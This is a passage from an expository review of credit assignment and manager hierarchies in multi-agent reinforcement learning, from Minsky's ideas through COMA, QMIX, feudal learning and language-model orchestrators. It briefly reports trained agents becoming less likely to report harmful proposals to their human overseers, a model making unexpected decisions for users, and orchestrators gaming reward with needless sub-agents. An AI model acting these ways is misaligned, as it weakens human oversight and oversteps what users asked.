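The store example also supports Minsky's claim that global reward can slow learning. If Bill secures the stock with probability p, an order is worth 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5 on average, which is positive only when p is more than one third. If Bill is still learning and secures the stock one time in five, an order is worth −2 on average, so under a shared reward Charles learns to stop selling. Without orders, G is 0 whatever Bill does, so Bill stops learning.

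Difference rewards do not prevent this, because they rank Charles's actions exactly as G does. Local reward does prevent it, because Bill rewards every order and Charles would therefore go on selling. Each order would give Bill another chance to discover that securing the stock is worth 15. Until he did, the firm would lose an average of 2 per order. Losses like this are why Minsky preferred global reward when mistakes are dangerous.

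### Learning to divide the credit

Later methods learn an estimate of each agent's contribution, so the designer does not have to supply one. In COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, Jakob Foerster and colleagues trained a central critic, a network that estimates the team's Q-value for any combination of actions. The critic sees the whole situation during training, but afterwards each agent acts alone. COMA replaces the fixed default with an average over everything the agent might have done:

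Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ) Q(s, a with aᵢ replaced by a′ᵢ)

Here πᵢ(a′ᵢ) is the probability that agent i's current policy gives to the action a′ᵢ, and the other agents' actions stay the same. The result, Aᵢ, is called an *advantage* and measures how much better an action was than the agent's usual behaviour. If Bill secures the stock nine times out of ten, the average once Charles has sold is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5, and failing to secure it has an advantage of −5 − 8.5 = −13.5. If Bill secures it one time in five, the average is −2, and the same failure has an advantage of −3.

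Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in 2018 on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit had its own policy and a limited view. On average, COMA did better than the other methods they tested that also used a critic to train separate policies. Its best runs were competitive with controllers given a view of the whole battlefield.

Peter Sunehag and colleagues introduced *value-decomposition networks* (VDN) in 2017. Each agent has its own Q-values, and training adjusts them so that their sum predicts the team's reward. VDN learns how to divide the total, whereas the systems that added up modules' Q-values in Ms. Pac-Man needed designers to divide the reward beforehand. Sunehag's team wanted to solve what they called the "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns something useful and a second stops exploring because its attempts interfere with the first. VDN did better than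 a shared reward in several two-player grid games.

VDN's sum of the agents' Q-values describes many teams poorly, so in 2018 Tabish Rashid and colleagues replaced it with a learned function in a method called QMIX. The function can have almost any shape, as long as raising one agent's Q-value never lowers the team's. If each agent chooses the action with its own highest Q-value, the team therefore gets the combination with the highest estimated team value. QMIX clearly outperformed VDN on battles in StarCraft II.

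The store shows what both methods leave out. If all four combinations of actions occur equally often and neither agent can see what the other does, these are the closest estimates each method can reach:

| | True result | Best sum (VDN) | Best fit under QMIX's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, stock secured | 10 | 6.25 | 10 |
| Order, no stock | −5 | −1.25 | −2.5 |
| No order, stock secured | 0 | 3.75 | 0 |
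| No order, no stock | 0 | −3.75 | −2.5 |

Both methods correctly favour an order with stock secured, but neither can represent that an order without stock is worse than no order. Charles has a single ranking of his two actions, and no ranking is right both with and without stock. SNARC's agents had the same problem with their knobs, and the remedy is the same. If Charles can see whether the stock is there, he can learn a separate value for each case, which in Minsky's terms is learning to check the inventory.

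Methods designed for credit assignment may not all be necessary. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies, from 2020 and 2022, in which agents trained with PPO on the team reward alone performed as well as agents trained with such methods. PPO is a standard method that improves a policy in small steps.

### Modules that share one body

The modules of a single robot have the same problem when the robot receives one reward for everything it does. Rothkopf and Ballard (2010), in *Credit assignment in multiple goal embodied visuomotor behavior*, gave each module a way to estimate its own share. Every module subtracts the other active modules' estimates from the global reward and moves its own estimate towards what remains:

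new r̂ᵢ = (1 − β) r̂ᵢ + β (G − sum of the other modules' estimates)

Here r̂ᵢ is module i's estimate of its reward, and β is a learning rate. The modules share only these numbers and need no information about one another's tasks.

This works only if the robot changes its combination of tasks from time to time. In one of Rothkopf and Ballard's simulations, a virtual person walked along a path, avoided obstacles and picked up litter. The true rewards were 0.8 for staying on the path, 1 for not hitting an obstacle and 4 for reaching a piece of litter. If the path and litter modules always worked together, they could learn only that their rewards add up to 4.8, because 2.4 each would fit as well as 0.8 and 4. If the path and obstacle modules also earn 1.8 together at times, and the obstacle and litter modules earn 5, only one set of rewards fits all three totals, so each module can learn its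 own.

In the simulation, two or three tasks were active in each episode. The modules used Sarsa to learn their Q-values. They started with random estimates of the true rewards and had good ones after 1,000 episodes.

The other test used a 5 × 5 grid with three pieces of food and a predator, drawn from larger sets for each episode. Learning rates from 0.01 to 0.2 worked, but at 0.5 the estimates did not settle, because four modules were active at once and each corrected half of the same error. Their combined correction was twice the error, which left them just as wrong in the opposite direction. Modules learned fastest when each adjusted its learning rate to how uncertain its own estimate was. This also kept a well-trained module from losing a good estimate when it was active alongside a new one.

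Rothkopf and Ballard do not cite Minsky, so their method only resembles his ideas, but they do cite Humphrys, who cited *The Society of Mind*. Their simple modules are much closer to Minsky's agents than the players in StarCraft are.

### One reward for a team of language models

Researchers now use reinforcement learning to train teams of language-model agents, which are much larger and more general than Minsky's agents. Team members are often copies of one model with different instructions. Training makes the text from successful attempts more likely, so the designer must decide which members' text to credit.

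The simplest answer is to credit everyone's. In *s³* (2026), eight separate teams attempt the same problem, and every piece of text that any member of team g produced receives the advantage

A = (R_g − R̄) / (σ + ε)

where R_g is the team's reward, R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two teams succeed and earn 1 while six fail and earn 0, the members of the successful teams get about 1.73 and the others about −0.58.

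A bad message in a successful team still gets 1.73, much as SNARC strengthened the wrong turns of a rat that reached its goal. But if such messages are just as common in failed teams, the gains and losses cancel out. Only behaviour that is more common in successful teams than in failed ones becomes more likely. *s³* therefore compares teams instead of dividing the credit within them.

Zarov and colleagues ran a much larger test of a shared reward when they trained Avalon-M1-Mini. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight other copies as specialists with their own roles. The copies communicate through a message board and shared files. They all receive the same advantage, based on the team's total reward, except for small local penalties on text that contains a faulty tool call. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3%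 to 51.8%, and scores improved on 12 of them.

This is good evidence that a shared reward can train a team of up to nine agents, but the gain is measured from the model's starting point, so it does not show whether dividing the credit would have worked better. The developers of another model, Kimi K2.5, avoided the problem by training only the agent that directs the others. According to Zarov and colleagues, the developers did so because the credit was ambiguous and training was unstable.

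### Paying each language model for its part

He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, compared several ways of dividing credit on a single task. Teams of small models searched a collection of documents for pairs of statements that contradict each other, and trained for 40 steps. Precision is the percentage of reported pairs that were real contradictions. The F1 score combines precision with the share of all contradictions that the team found:

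| Reward during training | Precision, 4 agents | F1, 4 agents | Precision, 8 agents | F1, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3 | 10.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 |
| Each agent's own success | 12.2 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| Shared team reward | 15.3 | 10.9 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| Shapley credit | 58.4 | 15.9 | 49.7 | 20.1 |

Teams trained by rewarding each agent's own success did worse than untrained teams. The agents reported more pairs, many of them wrong. He et al. proved that an extra claim raises the expected F1 score whenever its chance of being true is more than half the current score. The untrained team of four had an F1 score of 10.5%, so even a claim with a 6% chance of being true would raise its expected score.

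Shapley credit more likely has an advantage because it counts each wrong claim against the agent that made it. Under a shared reward, an agent's wrong claims are rewarded as much as the correct ones its teammates made in the same attempt. The threshold does not explain the advantage, since it applies to the team's score however the credit is divided. He and colleagues also passed half of each positive share back to the agents whose messages the finding built on, much as the older bucket brigade passes credit back along a chain. With eight agents, though, the F1 score rose only from 19.5 to 20.1, so most of the benefit there was in fewer false reports.

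Other projects calculate something close to a difference reward. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares the team's result with an estimate of what it would have been without one of the agents. When one agent thought about a problem before a second agent solved it, this method often improved mathematical reasoning, but the gains varied between models and sets of problems.

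Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, run the alternative instead of estimating it. Their method, C3, replaces one message with another and lets the team continue from that point to the end. The comparison is fair because the agents communicate only through text, so the written record contains everything the later agents read. In training a team of two, C3 beat a method that compares whole attempts. It also used 37% fewer training tokens than a multi-agent version of PPO, because the team had to rewrite only the messages after the replaced one. C3 carries out in actual runs the experiment of varying one element, which Minsky had imagined happening inside a mind. A physical robot could not do the same, because nobody can return the world to an earlier moment.

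Dividing credit seems to matter most when success depends on how the agents' answers fit together. *COSAC* (2026) tested four very small models that answered science questions in turn. When the reward required them to agree on the correct answer, giving each agent its own credit produced a final reward of 0.910, compared with 0.838 for a shared-reward method. When the reward depended on each agent being correct, the shared-reward method had the higher average, but the difference was within the range of uncertainty. The test used only ten questions, so the results are suggestive at best.

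Recent work has also returned to local reward. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) gives separate rewards for sharing information, for asking for it and for an agent's private answer. A message may contain both a useful fact and a pointless question, so each reward applies only to the relevant part of the text. Like Bill's reward to Charles, these rewards let an agent learn from a discussion that ends badly. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines the schemes, with one reward for the team's accuracy, a Shapley share for each agent and a further reward for using tools well.

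The largest reported gain comes from *Stronger-MAS* (2025), which compares an agent's output only with other outputs by the same agent at the same turn. Accuracy on planning tasks was 96.0–99.5%, against 14–47% for a single agent trained with reinforcement learning. Average gains were much smaller in coding (3.87–7.62 points) and mathematics (9.0–17.93 points). Because the comparison was with a single agent, these figures measure the benefit of the whole trained team, and it is hard to say how much came from how the method divides credit.

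Avalon-M1-Mini also gives a reason to qualify Minsky's claim that global reward makes agents responsible. Zarov and colleagues tested the team in scenarios where other agents proposed something harmful, such as a cyberattack. The agents almost always refused to take part, at every stage of training, but in two of the three scenarios they became less likely to report the proposal to the humans in charge. Zarov and colleagues suspect this is because training did not reward such reports, but did not test this. If they are right, a global reward makes agents responsible only for the results its designer chose to reward.

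## How managers set goals for the agents below them

In Minsky's example of a store, Charles followed his order faithfully, but the order to sell radios was a mistake. A society of Minsky agents depends heavily on good orders, because an agent like Grasp cannot judge what its work is for. Minsky and Papert thought that children become more capable partly by acquiring better managers.

### Papert's principle

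In Piaget's experiments, young children who see water poured from a wide jar into a narrow one tend to say that there is now more water, while older children say the amount is the same. Most explanations held that children develop new kinds of reasoning as they grow. In the 1960s Papert suggested that older children have also reorganised abilities they had when younger. Minsky named this idea Papert's principle. It holds that some crucial steps in mental growth depend on "acquiring new administrative ways to use what one already knows" as well as on new skills.

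A younger child may already have the agents Tall, Thin and Confined, but let Tall overrule the others. Confined answers that the amount of water is the same, because none got in or out. The older child has two extra managers, Appearance and History. When Tall and Thin disagree, Appearance gives no answer, which leaves the decision to History, which relies on Confined.

The wrong grouping would make matters worse. If Tall and Confined shared a manager, their answers of "more" and "the same" would conflict, and the manager would give no answer. Thin's answer would then prevail, and the child would say there was less water. Minsky suggests that a mind should group agents with similar skills, such as Tall and Thin, which both judge by appearance, but he doesn't explain how the mind would find the similarities.

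Appearance and History only decide which agent's answer is used. Builder instead assigns work to other agents, and Papert's principle does not specify how a manager could learn to assign work well.

### A maze divided among managers

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) showed how managers could learn which tasks to set while the agents below them learned to carry them out. The learner had to find a hidden goal in a square maze. One manager was responsible for the whole maze and had a sub-manager for each quarter. Each quarter was divided among further sub-managers in the same way, down to single squares, which takes five rounds of quartering in a 32 × 32 maze.

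Most managers can give five commands. Four send the learner north, south, east or west into the next region, and the fifth tells it to search its current region for the goal. The manager of the whole maze can only order a search, and the lowest level can only move.

Each command becomes part of the state of the sub-manager that receives it. When a manager in the middle of the hierarchy receives the command "east", for example, it uses its Q-values for that command and for the learner's current part of its region to choose a command for the level below. The region has four parts, and the manager can receive five commands and give five, so it needs 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 Q-values. Humphrys's plug-seeking module, one of the closest things to a Minsky agent in reinforcement learning, stored a similar number, 90.

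The command "east" has no meaning for a sub-manager at first. It only selects a different set of Q-values, and the sub-manager learns values that move it east because the manager rewards it for doing so. Minsky's polynemes also rely on learned responses to signals that don't describe what they stand for.

In what Dayan and Hinton called *reward hiding*, a manager rewards its sub-manager for carrying out a command, even if the command was a mistake. A sub-manager that fails to carry out the command gets no reward, even if it happens to achieve the manager's own goal. Low-level managers can therefore become good at moving around before the learner has ever found the goal. The rule closely resembles Minsky's local reward, but Dayan and Hinton do not cite him.

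Under a second rule, *information hiding*, a sub-manager has no information about the task its manager received from above, and the manager has none about how the sub-manager carried out a command. The manager needs only a test of success and a measure of the effort, such as the number of steps. Minsky had pointed out that high and low levels of the mind have almost no information about each other, which makes it hard to assign credit. Dayan and Hinton used this separation to keep each manager's learning problem small.

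Managers also learn only from steps on which every level below them obeyed. Suppose a manager orders a move east, but an untrained sub-manager goes south and the learner finds the goal there. Without this rule, the manager would credit "east" with a success that came from going south. The lowest levels learn first because the levels above can learn little until their commands have the intended effect. Later the top levels learn quickly, since they choose between only a few large regions.

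On the 32 × 32 maze, the hierarchy was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first. Many of its moves did not carry out the commands from above, and it had to learn not to attempt impossible moves or order searches in the wrong places. It then improved much faster, because a manager could send the learner straight to a distant region without exploring everything on the way. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the hierarchy again started slowly and then improved faster than ordinary Q-learning. It was slow to stop searching the old place, but it had already learned how to get around the maze. In tests on mazes of different sizes, the hierarchy overtook ordinary Q-learning sooner when the task was more complex.

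Dayan and Hinton warned that they had made little effort to tune the learning parameters, so the comparison shows that the method can help but is poor evidence of how much. They also described several weaknesses:

- Every sub-manager has to learn every task its manager might set, including useless ones, so the method suits settings where the tasks change.
- The boundaries between regions can lead to poor routes. At one square, the trained learner went north although south was better.
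- A high-level manager may lack a detail it needs. For example, if a wall splits a region in two and only one half has an exit to the east, a manager that knows only which region the learner is in cannot tell whether "east" will work. Dayan and Hinton thought this could make a problem insoluble.

The effects of a manager's commands also change as its sub-managers improve, so each manager learns in an environment that keeps shifting. In 2023 Diogo Carvalho, Francisco Melo and Pedro Santos proved that Q-learning still converges to the correct solution at every level. Their argument, summarised in AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024), is that the shifts fade as the lower levels settle. The proof assumes a given hierarchy, so a designer has to find a suitable one.

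### Choosing from a list of skills

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh developed a different kind of hierarchy in 1999, in which the manager chooses from a list of skills. Each skill, or *option*, consists of a policy for part of a task, a condition for starting it and a condition for stopping. A robot might have an option for walking to a door. It can start the option anywhere in the room, and the option ends when the robot reaches the door.

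The manager learns a Q-value for each option o much as an ordinary learner does for each action. If the option takes k steps, the update is

new Q(s, o) = Q(s, o) + α [ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

where s′ is the state in which the option stops. Suppose walking to the door takes four steps and earns nothing, but the best option at the door is worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the new estimate for walking to the door is 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6. A single update carries the value back across all four steps. A one-step Q-learner whose values start at zero would need four trips, because the value moves back only one step each time.

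Designers usually specify each option's goal. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) explains that when a system learns the options and the manager together, the hierarchy tends to collapse. Either one option takes over the whole task, or the manager switches options at every step and so decides everything itself.

### A manager that gives directions

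Vezhnevets and colleagues avoided this problem by returning to the idea of a manager that sets goals. They credit the idea to Dayan and Hinton and do not cite Minsky. Their system, FeUdal Networks, played video games with two neural-network modules. The Manager turns the screen into a list of numbers, its own description of the state, and outputs a direction in which those numbers should change. The Worker chooses the moves. A direction can be useful in many places, unlike a particular target state. In a submarine game, for example, one direction made the Worker surface for air.

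The Worker earns a reward for following the Manager's recent directions:

reward = (1/c) Σ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ)

Here sₜ is the present state, gₜ₋ᵢ is the direction the Manager gave i steps ago, and the sum runs over the last c steps, with c set to ten in the experiments. The cosine is 1 if the state has since changed in exactly the direction given, 0 if it has changed at right angles to it, and −1 if it has changed in the opposite direction.

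Suppose c is 2, the state has only two numbers, and the Manager set the goal "east" both times. The Worker went east and then north. Its latest step was at right angles to the goal, which gives 0. Its overall movement across both steps was north-east, which gives about 0.71. The reward is the average of these two values, about 0.35. Two steps east would have given a reward of 1.

The Manager learns only from the game's reward. If the reward is higher than predicted, training turns the Manager's goal towards the direction the state actually moved, and if it is lower, away from that direction. The Manager can therefore learn from a step even when the Worker did not follow its goal, whereas Dayan and Hinton's managers had to ignore such steps.

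FeUdal Networks did best in games where rewards come late. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb past lethal traps to fetch a key before scoring anything. A network without a Manager took over 300 million observations to finish the first room, which is worth 400 points, and made no further progress until about 900 million. FeUdal Networks finished that room in under 200 million, went on to several others and scored up to 2,600 points. Two of the goals the Manager learned were roughly the ladder and the key, which earlier researchers had specified by hand. In Asterix, the system scored more than 20 times as much as Option-Critic, a method that learns options.

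These results are from 2017 and are now mainly of historical interest. They come from the best five of 100 runs for each method, so they show what the system could do with good settings, not how it typically performed. The network without a Manager did better in Seaquest, Breakout and Alien. Quick rewards seem to matter more than long plans in Seaquest and Breakout.

### Training only the manager

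Some language-model agents now direct others in a similar way. An *orchestrator* is a language model that divides a task, creates other language-model agents, called sub-agents, and gives each one instructions. Sub-agents are far more capable than Minsky's agents, and they can understand an instruction in plain English without first learning what it means.

The best-documented example is the "agent swarm" in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. Reinforcement learning trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on frozen earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their answers as information from its environment. It first directs small sub-agents, which need less compute, and then larger ones. Freezing the sub-agents prevents the orchestrator's environment from shifting as it learns, which was the problem in the feudal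 maze.

The reward for the orchestrator has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (sub-agents created) + λ₂ × (subtasks finished) + (quality of the result)

The Kimi Team added the first part, a reward for creating sub-agents, because an orchestrator easily ends up doing all the work itself, which they call "serial collapse". But this reward also encourages the orchestrator to create sub-agents needlessly, so the second part rewards it when the sub-agents complete their subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the quality of the result.

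Training also limits the number of *critical steps*, which are the steps in the slowest chain of work. Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start three sub-agents, which then need 10, 10 and 40 steps. That makes 1 + 40 = 41 critical steps, because the other two sub-agents finish while the slowest is still working. Dividing the same 60 steps evenly would reduce the number to 21. A fourth sub-agent with a pointless five-step job would not change either figure, so the orchestrator has little to gain from creating it.

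The Kimi Team compared the swarm with a single copy of K2.5 on two tests of web research and one of their own:

| Test | Single agent | Agent swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many items) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| In-house test of large parallel tasks | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster, and its advantage grew as the target score rose. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long search fills it. On BrowseComp, a single agent that discarded its history scored 74.9, so most of the swarm's advantage there may have come from giving each sub-agent a fresh context window. The swarm also hides information much as Dayan and Hinton's managers did, because each sub-agent returns only its relevant findings to the orchestrator.

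Neither the table nor the training record separates the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of learning to divide it well. Accuracy rose steadily while training changed only the orchestrator, which may well have become better at dividing work. But the orchestrator also moved from small sub-agents to larger ones, so some of the rise may have come from more capable sub-agents. Any gain from better administration would fit Papert's principle, but only as a resemblance, because the Kimi Team do not cite Minsky.

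Moonshot has since enlarged the swarm from at most 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps in K2.5 to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps in K2.6, according to Zhang (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm* describes the method as "Freeze the Players, Train Only the Coach" and lists the same three kinds of reward.

Improvements in the underlying model have mattered at least as much. In July 2026 Kimi (2026) announced K3, a much larger model that can take in a million tokens (words or word fragments) at once. It scored 90.4 on BrowseComp without discarding or summarising anything, well above the K2.5 swarm. In October Kimi followed it with K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 trained with far more reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects. Papert's principle allows for growth through both new skills and better administration,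 and these models show that the gains from new skills can be larger.

### Other ways to build an orchestrator

In *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy*, Ahn, Kim and Choi (2025) built a system for the war game StarCraft II in which they trained the workers but not the manager. They name Minsky's theory as their inspiration. The workers are small language models trained to imitate expert players, with three specialists for each of the game's three races. One might favour aircraft and another ground forces. Each specialist proposes three minutes of actions, with reasons. The manager, a general-purpose language model, then compares the proposals, resolves the conflicts and writes a single plan. If more than ten enemy units appear, it drops the plan and requests new proposals.

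Playing as the Protoss race against the Zerg, this team won 82% of 50 games at the seventh difficulty level, where the best earlier system to attempt that level won 25%. It won 16% at the tenth level, but with either of the other two races it won no games above the seventh. The specialists are far too large to be Minsky agents, but the planner's job resembles that of Appearance and History because it combines existing skills without teaching new ones.

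A manager doesn't have to be more capable than its workers, just as Builder has less building skill than the agents it switches on. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), the orchestrator has 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and directs models with 20 to 30 billion. It first learned from 4,470 successful examples, chosen with a preference for those that recovered from a failed tool, and then trained on 3,742 mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. These were problems that a larger model solved on only some attempts, because a problem that always has the same outcome gives a learner nothing to compare.

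Dayan and Hinton noted that a manager can control its subordinates by choosing among them and by setting their tasks, but they studied only task-setting. The orchestrator in *E³-Orch* (2026) does both. It sets an intermediate goal, divides it into subtasks and assigns each one to a language-model agent based on a profile of the agent's abilities, cost and tools. A subtask starts as soon as those it depends on are finished. The orchestrator then reads the results and either sets another goal or gives a final answer.

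Researchers have paid little attention to deciding when to stop. An option has its own stopping condition, but when Zhang reviewed 84 publications and systems in May 2026, he found no method that explicitly used reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator to stop. He also could not tell from the public documents for OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which both run several agents in parallel, whether reinforcement learning had been used to train them to coordinate.

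### When the order is wrong

Under reward hiding, agents learn to carry out their managers' orders well, even when the orders are bad. After the goal moved in Dayan and Hinton's maze, managers kept ordering searches of its old location, and a sub-manager could still earn its reward by obeying. Only the managers above it could correct the mistake, by learning to send the learner elsewhere.

FeUdal Networks reduces the danger of a Worker following bad orders by rewarding it for success in the game as well as for obedience. The Worker tries to maximise R + αRᴵ, where R is the reward from the game, Rᴵ is the reward for following the Manager's directions and α sets how much obedience counts. Suppose the Manager sends a robot east, where there is a hole. Going east earns an obedience reward of 1, but falling in gives a game reward of −5. If only obedience counts, the Worker learns to walk into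 the hole. If α is 1, walking in earns −5 + 1 = −4, so the Worker learns to disobey. When Vezhnevets and colleagues trained the Worker on obedience alone, the system scored lower than the full version. This is evidence against hiding the main goal completely from the Worker, at least when it can see enough of the game to recognise a bad order.

An orchestrator can also follow its instructions literally while missing their purpose. The Kimi Team use the term "spurious parallelism" for creating many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully. Their reward for finished subtasks is meant to prevent this, but it is not enough on its own if the subtasks are trivial. Suppose each part of the reward runs from 0 to 1, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.2. An orchestrator that sets only trivial subtasks could earn 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 for a useless answer, while one that works alone and succeeds 30%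 of the time would average 0.3. Working alone earns more only once the two weights add up to less than 0.3, which is a good reason to reduce them to zero.

An orchestrator with many useful sub-agents may still save little time by using them. *SwarmBench* (2026) measured the average number of sub-agents running at once and how much time this saved compared with running them one after another. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Sub-agents can run at the same time without finishing the task sooner if they repeat one another's work or wait for one another.

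Sub-agents that understand language can also fail by completing a subtask in a way that doesn't serve the orchestrator's goal. If an orchestrator asks for three sources on battery fires, a sub-agent might return three pages that mention battery fires but don't help with the question. A test that only counts sources would accept them. A more independent sub-agent might notice the problem and look for better sources, but it might also replace the orchestrator's goal with its own. Kimi lists "excessive proactiveness" among K3's limitations, because the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when the request is ambiguous. Kimi advises developers who need firm boundaries to write them explicitly into the model's instructions.

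## How agents can trade for control

A manager has to decide which agent should act and how much its work was worth. In a market, the agents settle both questions by bidding. The highest bidder acts and then sells control to the next winner, so an agent makes money by leaving the world in a state that another agent will pay for. Researchers have built reinforcement learners on this principle since the 1980s.

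### Holland's bucket brigade

The first system in which agents traded for control was probably John Holland's bucket brigade of 1985, according to *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2001). Holland published it a year before *The Society of Mind*, so it did not come from the book, but his agents are about as simple as Minsky's. Each agent, called a classifier, is a single rule with a condition and a message. When the condition matches something on a shared message list, the classifier can bid to post its own message. Some messages make a robot move.

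Each classifier has a store of money, called its strength, and stronger classifiers bid more. The winners pay their bids to the classifiers that acted just before them and made their turn possible. An outside critic adds money when the system does something useful. Classifiers that run out of money disappear, and the system generates new ones.

Suppose the critic gives a robot a reward of 10 for putting a block on a tower. The robot's classifiers Grasp and Place each start with a strength of 20 and bid a tenth of their strength to act. On the first attempt, Grasp pays its bid of 2. Place then pays Grasp 2, puts the block on the tower and receives the 10. Grasp is back at 20, and Place has 28. On the second attempt, Place bids 2.8, so Grasp makes a profit of 0.8. After many attempts, both strengths approach 100 and both bids approach 10, although the critic only ever rewards Place.

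A bucket brigade combines the local and global reward of Minsky's store. The agent that delivers the goods would pay Charles, and it would have no reason to bid for an order it had no stock to fill. Each payment involves only neighbouring agents, but the money comes from the success of the whole system.

In Holland's system, however, classifiers could create money out of nothing, which could cause inflation. In 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a system in which the total amount of money changed only through outside rewards and consumption.

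### Baum's Hayek system

Holland's system had another loophole: an agent could sometimes profit from an action that harmed the system as a whole. Eric Baum's Hayek system, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, closed it with strict property rights. Only one agent at a time owns the right to act, and it sells that right to the highest bidder. The owner keeps any reward that arrives while it is in control. An agent's bid is separate from its wealth, so a rich agent does not automatically bid more. Wealthy agents pay to create children, sometimes with altered rules, and take a share of the children's profits. The system removes agents that go bankrupt.

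Baum also noticed in 1996 that an agent's best bid is the Q-value of its action. If an agent bids more than its action will bring in, it loses money, and if it bids less, a worse agent may win. Baum did not prove that a society of bidding agents would arrive at these values.

Hayek's best-known task was to copy the colours of one stack of blocks by moving other blocks between three stacks. Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported a set of five rules that could do this for a stack of any height. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt Hayek and first gave it those five rules. It copied stacks of 20 blocks within 800 attempts and stacks of 30 within 1,000. When they let the agents create new agents, progress slowed greatly, probably because each new agent bid slightly more than the established ones and so interrupted a working solution.

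Without the five rules, the rebuilt system usually reached a height of five and then stopped improving. Kwee and colleagues concluded that "making Hayek stable still seems to remain an art". The failure suggests that Baum's results depended on careful tuning, but it does not refute them, because Kwee and colleagues had changed some details of the program, including how it set rewards and updated bids.

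Their other test, in a simple maze, went better. Two places in the maze looked identical but required opposite moves, much like the junctions that had confused SNARC. They gave the system one bit of memory, and agents could buy the right to change it. After about 1,000 attempts, the agents were setting the bit before they reached the ambiguous places. The population had grown to 1,000 or more and then shrunk to eight.

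### The cloned Vickrey society

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) supplied the missing theory. The paper opens with a passage from Minsky's *The Society of Mind* that includes the question, "What kinds of smaller entities cooperate inside your mind to do your work?" Its link to the book is therefore explicit, although its method develops Holland's and Baum's.

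They call each agent a *primitive*. It consists of a bidding policy, which turns the current state into a bid, and a transformation, which changes that state into another. The transformation might be a single action, such as moving left. Training adjusts only the bidding policy, to increase the primitive's profit. The winner's profit is

U = r + γ × (highest bid in the next state) − (second-highest bid in the current state)

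where r is the reward for its action. The losers get 0.

The last term comes from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose winning is worth 0.72 to a primitive. If it bids 1 and its nearest rival bids 0.9, it wins, pays 0.9 and loses 0.18. If it bids 0.5 and the rival bids 0.6, it misses a profit of 0.12. A bid of 0.72 avoids both mistakes, whatever the rival bids. The primitive's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, just as an agent with a difference reward cannot influence the term subtracted from that reward. In Holland's auction the winner pays its own bid, so the primitive would do better to bid just above its rival.

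An agent should bid what its turn is worth, which depends on the bids in the next state. Suppose a robot has to grasp a block and then place it, with a final reward of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.9. Placing the block ends the task, so the primitive Place should bid 0.8. Grasp earns no reward itself but can sell the next state to Place, so it should bid 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Both bids are the Q-values of the actions. Chang and colleagues' proof for tasks of limited length works backwards in the same way. At the last step, a truthful bid equals the reward. If everyone bids truthfully at one step, the value of winning the previous step is the Q-value of the agent's action, so truthful bidding is best there too. Truthful bidding is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The highest bidder then always has the best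 action, so the society follows the best overall policy.

### Why each primitive needs a clone

In this example, Grasp's income depends on Place's bid of 0.8, but Place pays only the second-highest bid. If Place's only rival, which would knock the tower over, bids 0, Place pays nothing. Place could then bid 5 at no extra cost, and Grasp would learn to value its turn at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Chang and colleagues call such inflated values a market bubble.

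To fix this, they give every primitive a clone with the same transformation. At the truthful equilibrium, both copies of Place bid 0.8, so the winner pays 0.8 and the accounts balance. The winner's reward is also 0.8, so it makes no profit. The winning copy of Grasp also breaks even, at 0.72.

Clones also help against bad equilibria. Suppose one primitive's action is worth 1 and another's is worth 2, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins, pays 0 and gains 1. The second could win only by bidding more than 100, and it would then pay 100 and lose 98. Neither can gain by changing its bid alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium, even though the society earns 1 when it could earn 2.

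If the first primitive has a clone that also bids 100, the winner pays 100 for something worth 1. The loss of 99 is a strong training signal to lower the bid. This works only if the clone also bids high. If one copy bids 100 and every other primitive bids 0, no primitive can gain by changing only its own bid, and the bad equilibrium remains. In the main experiments, each pair of clones shared one bidding policy, so their bids were unlikely to differ this much. The theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that learning will reach it.

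### What the experiments found

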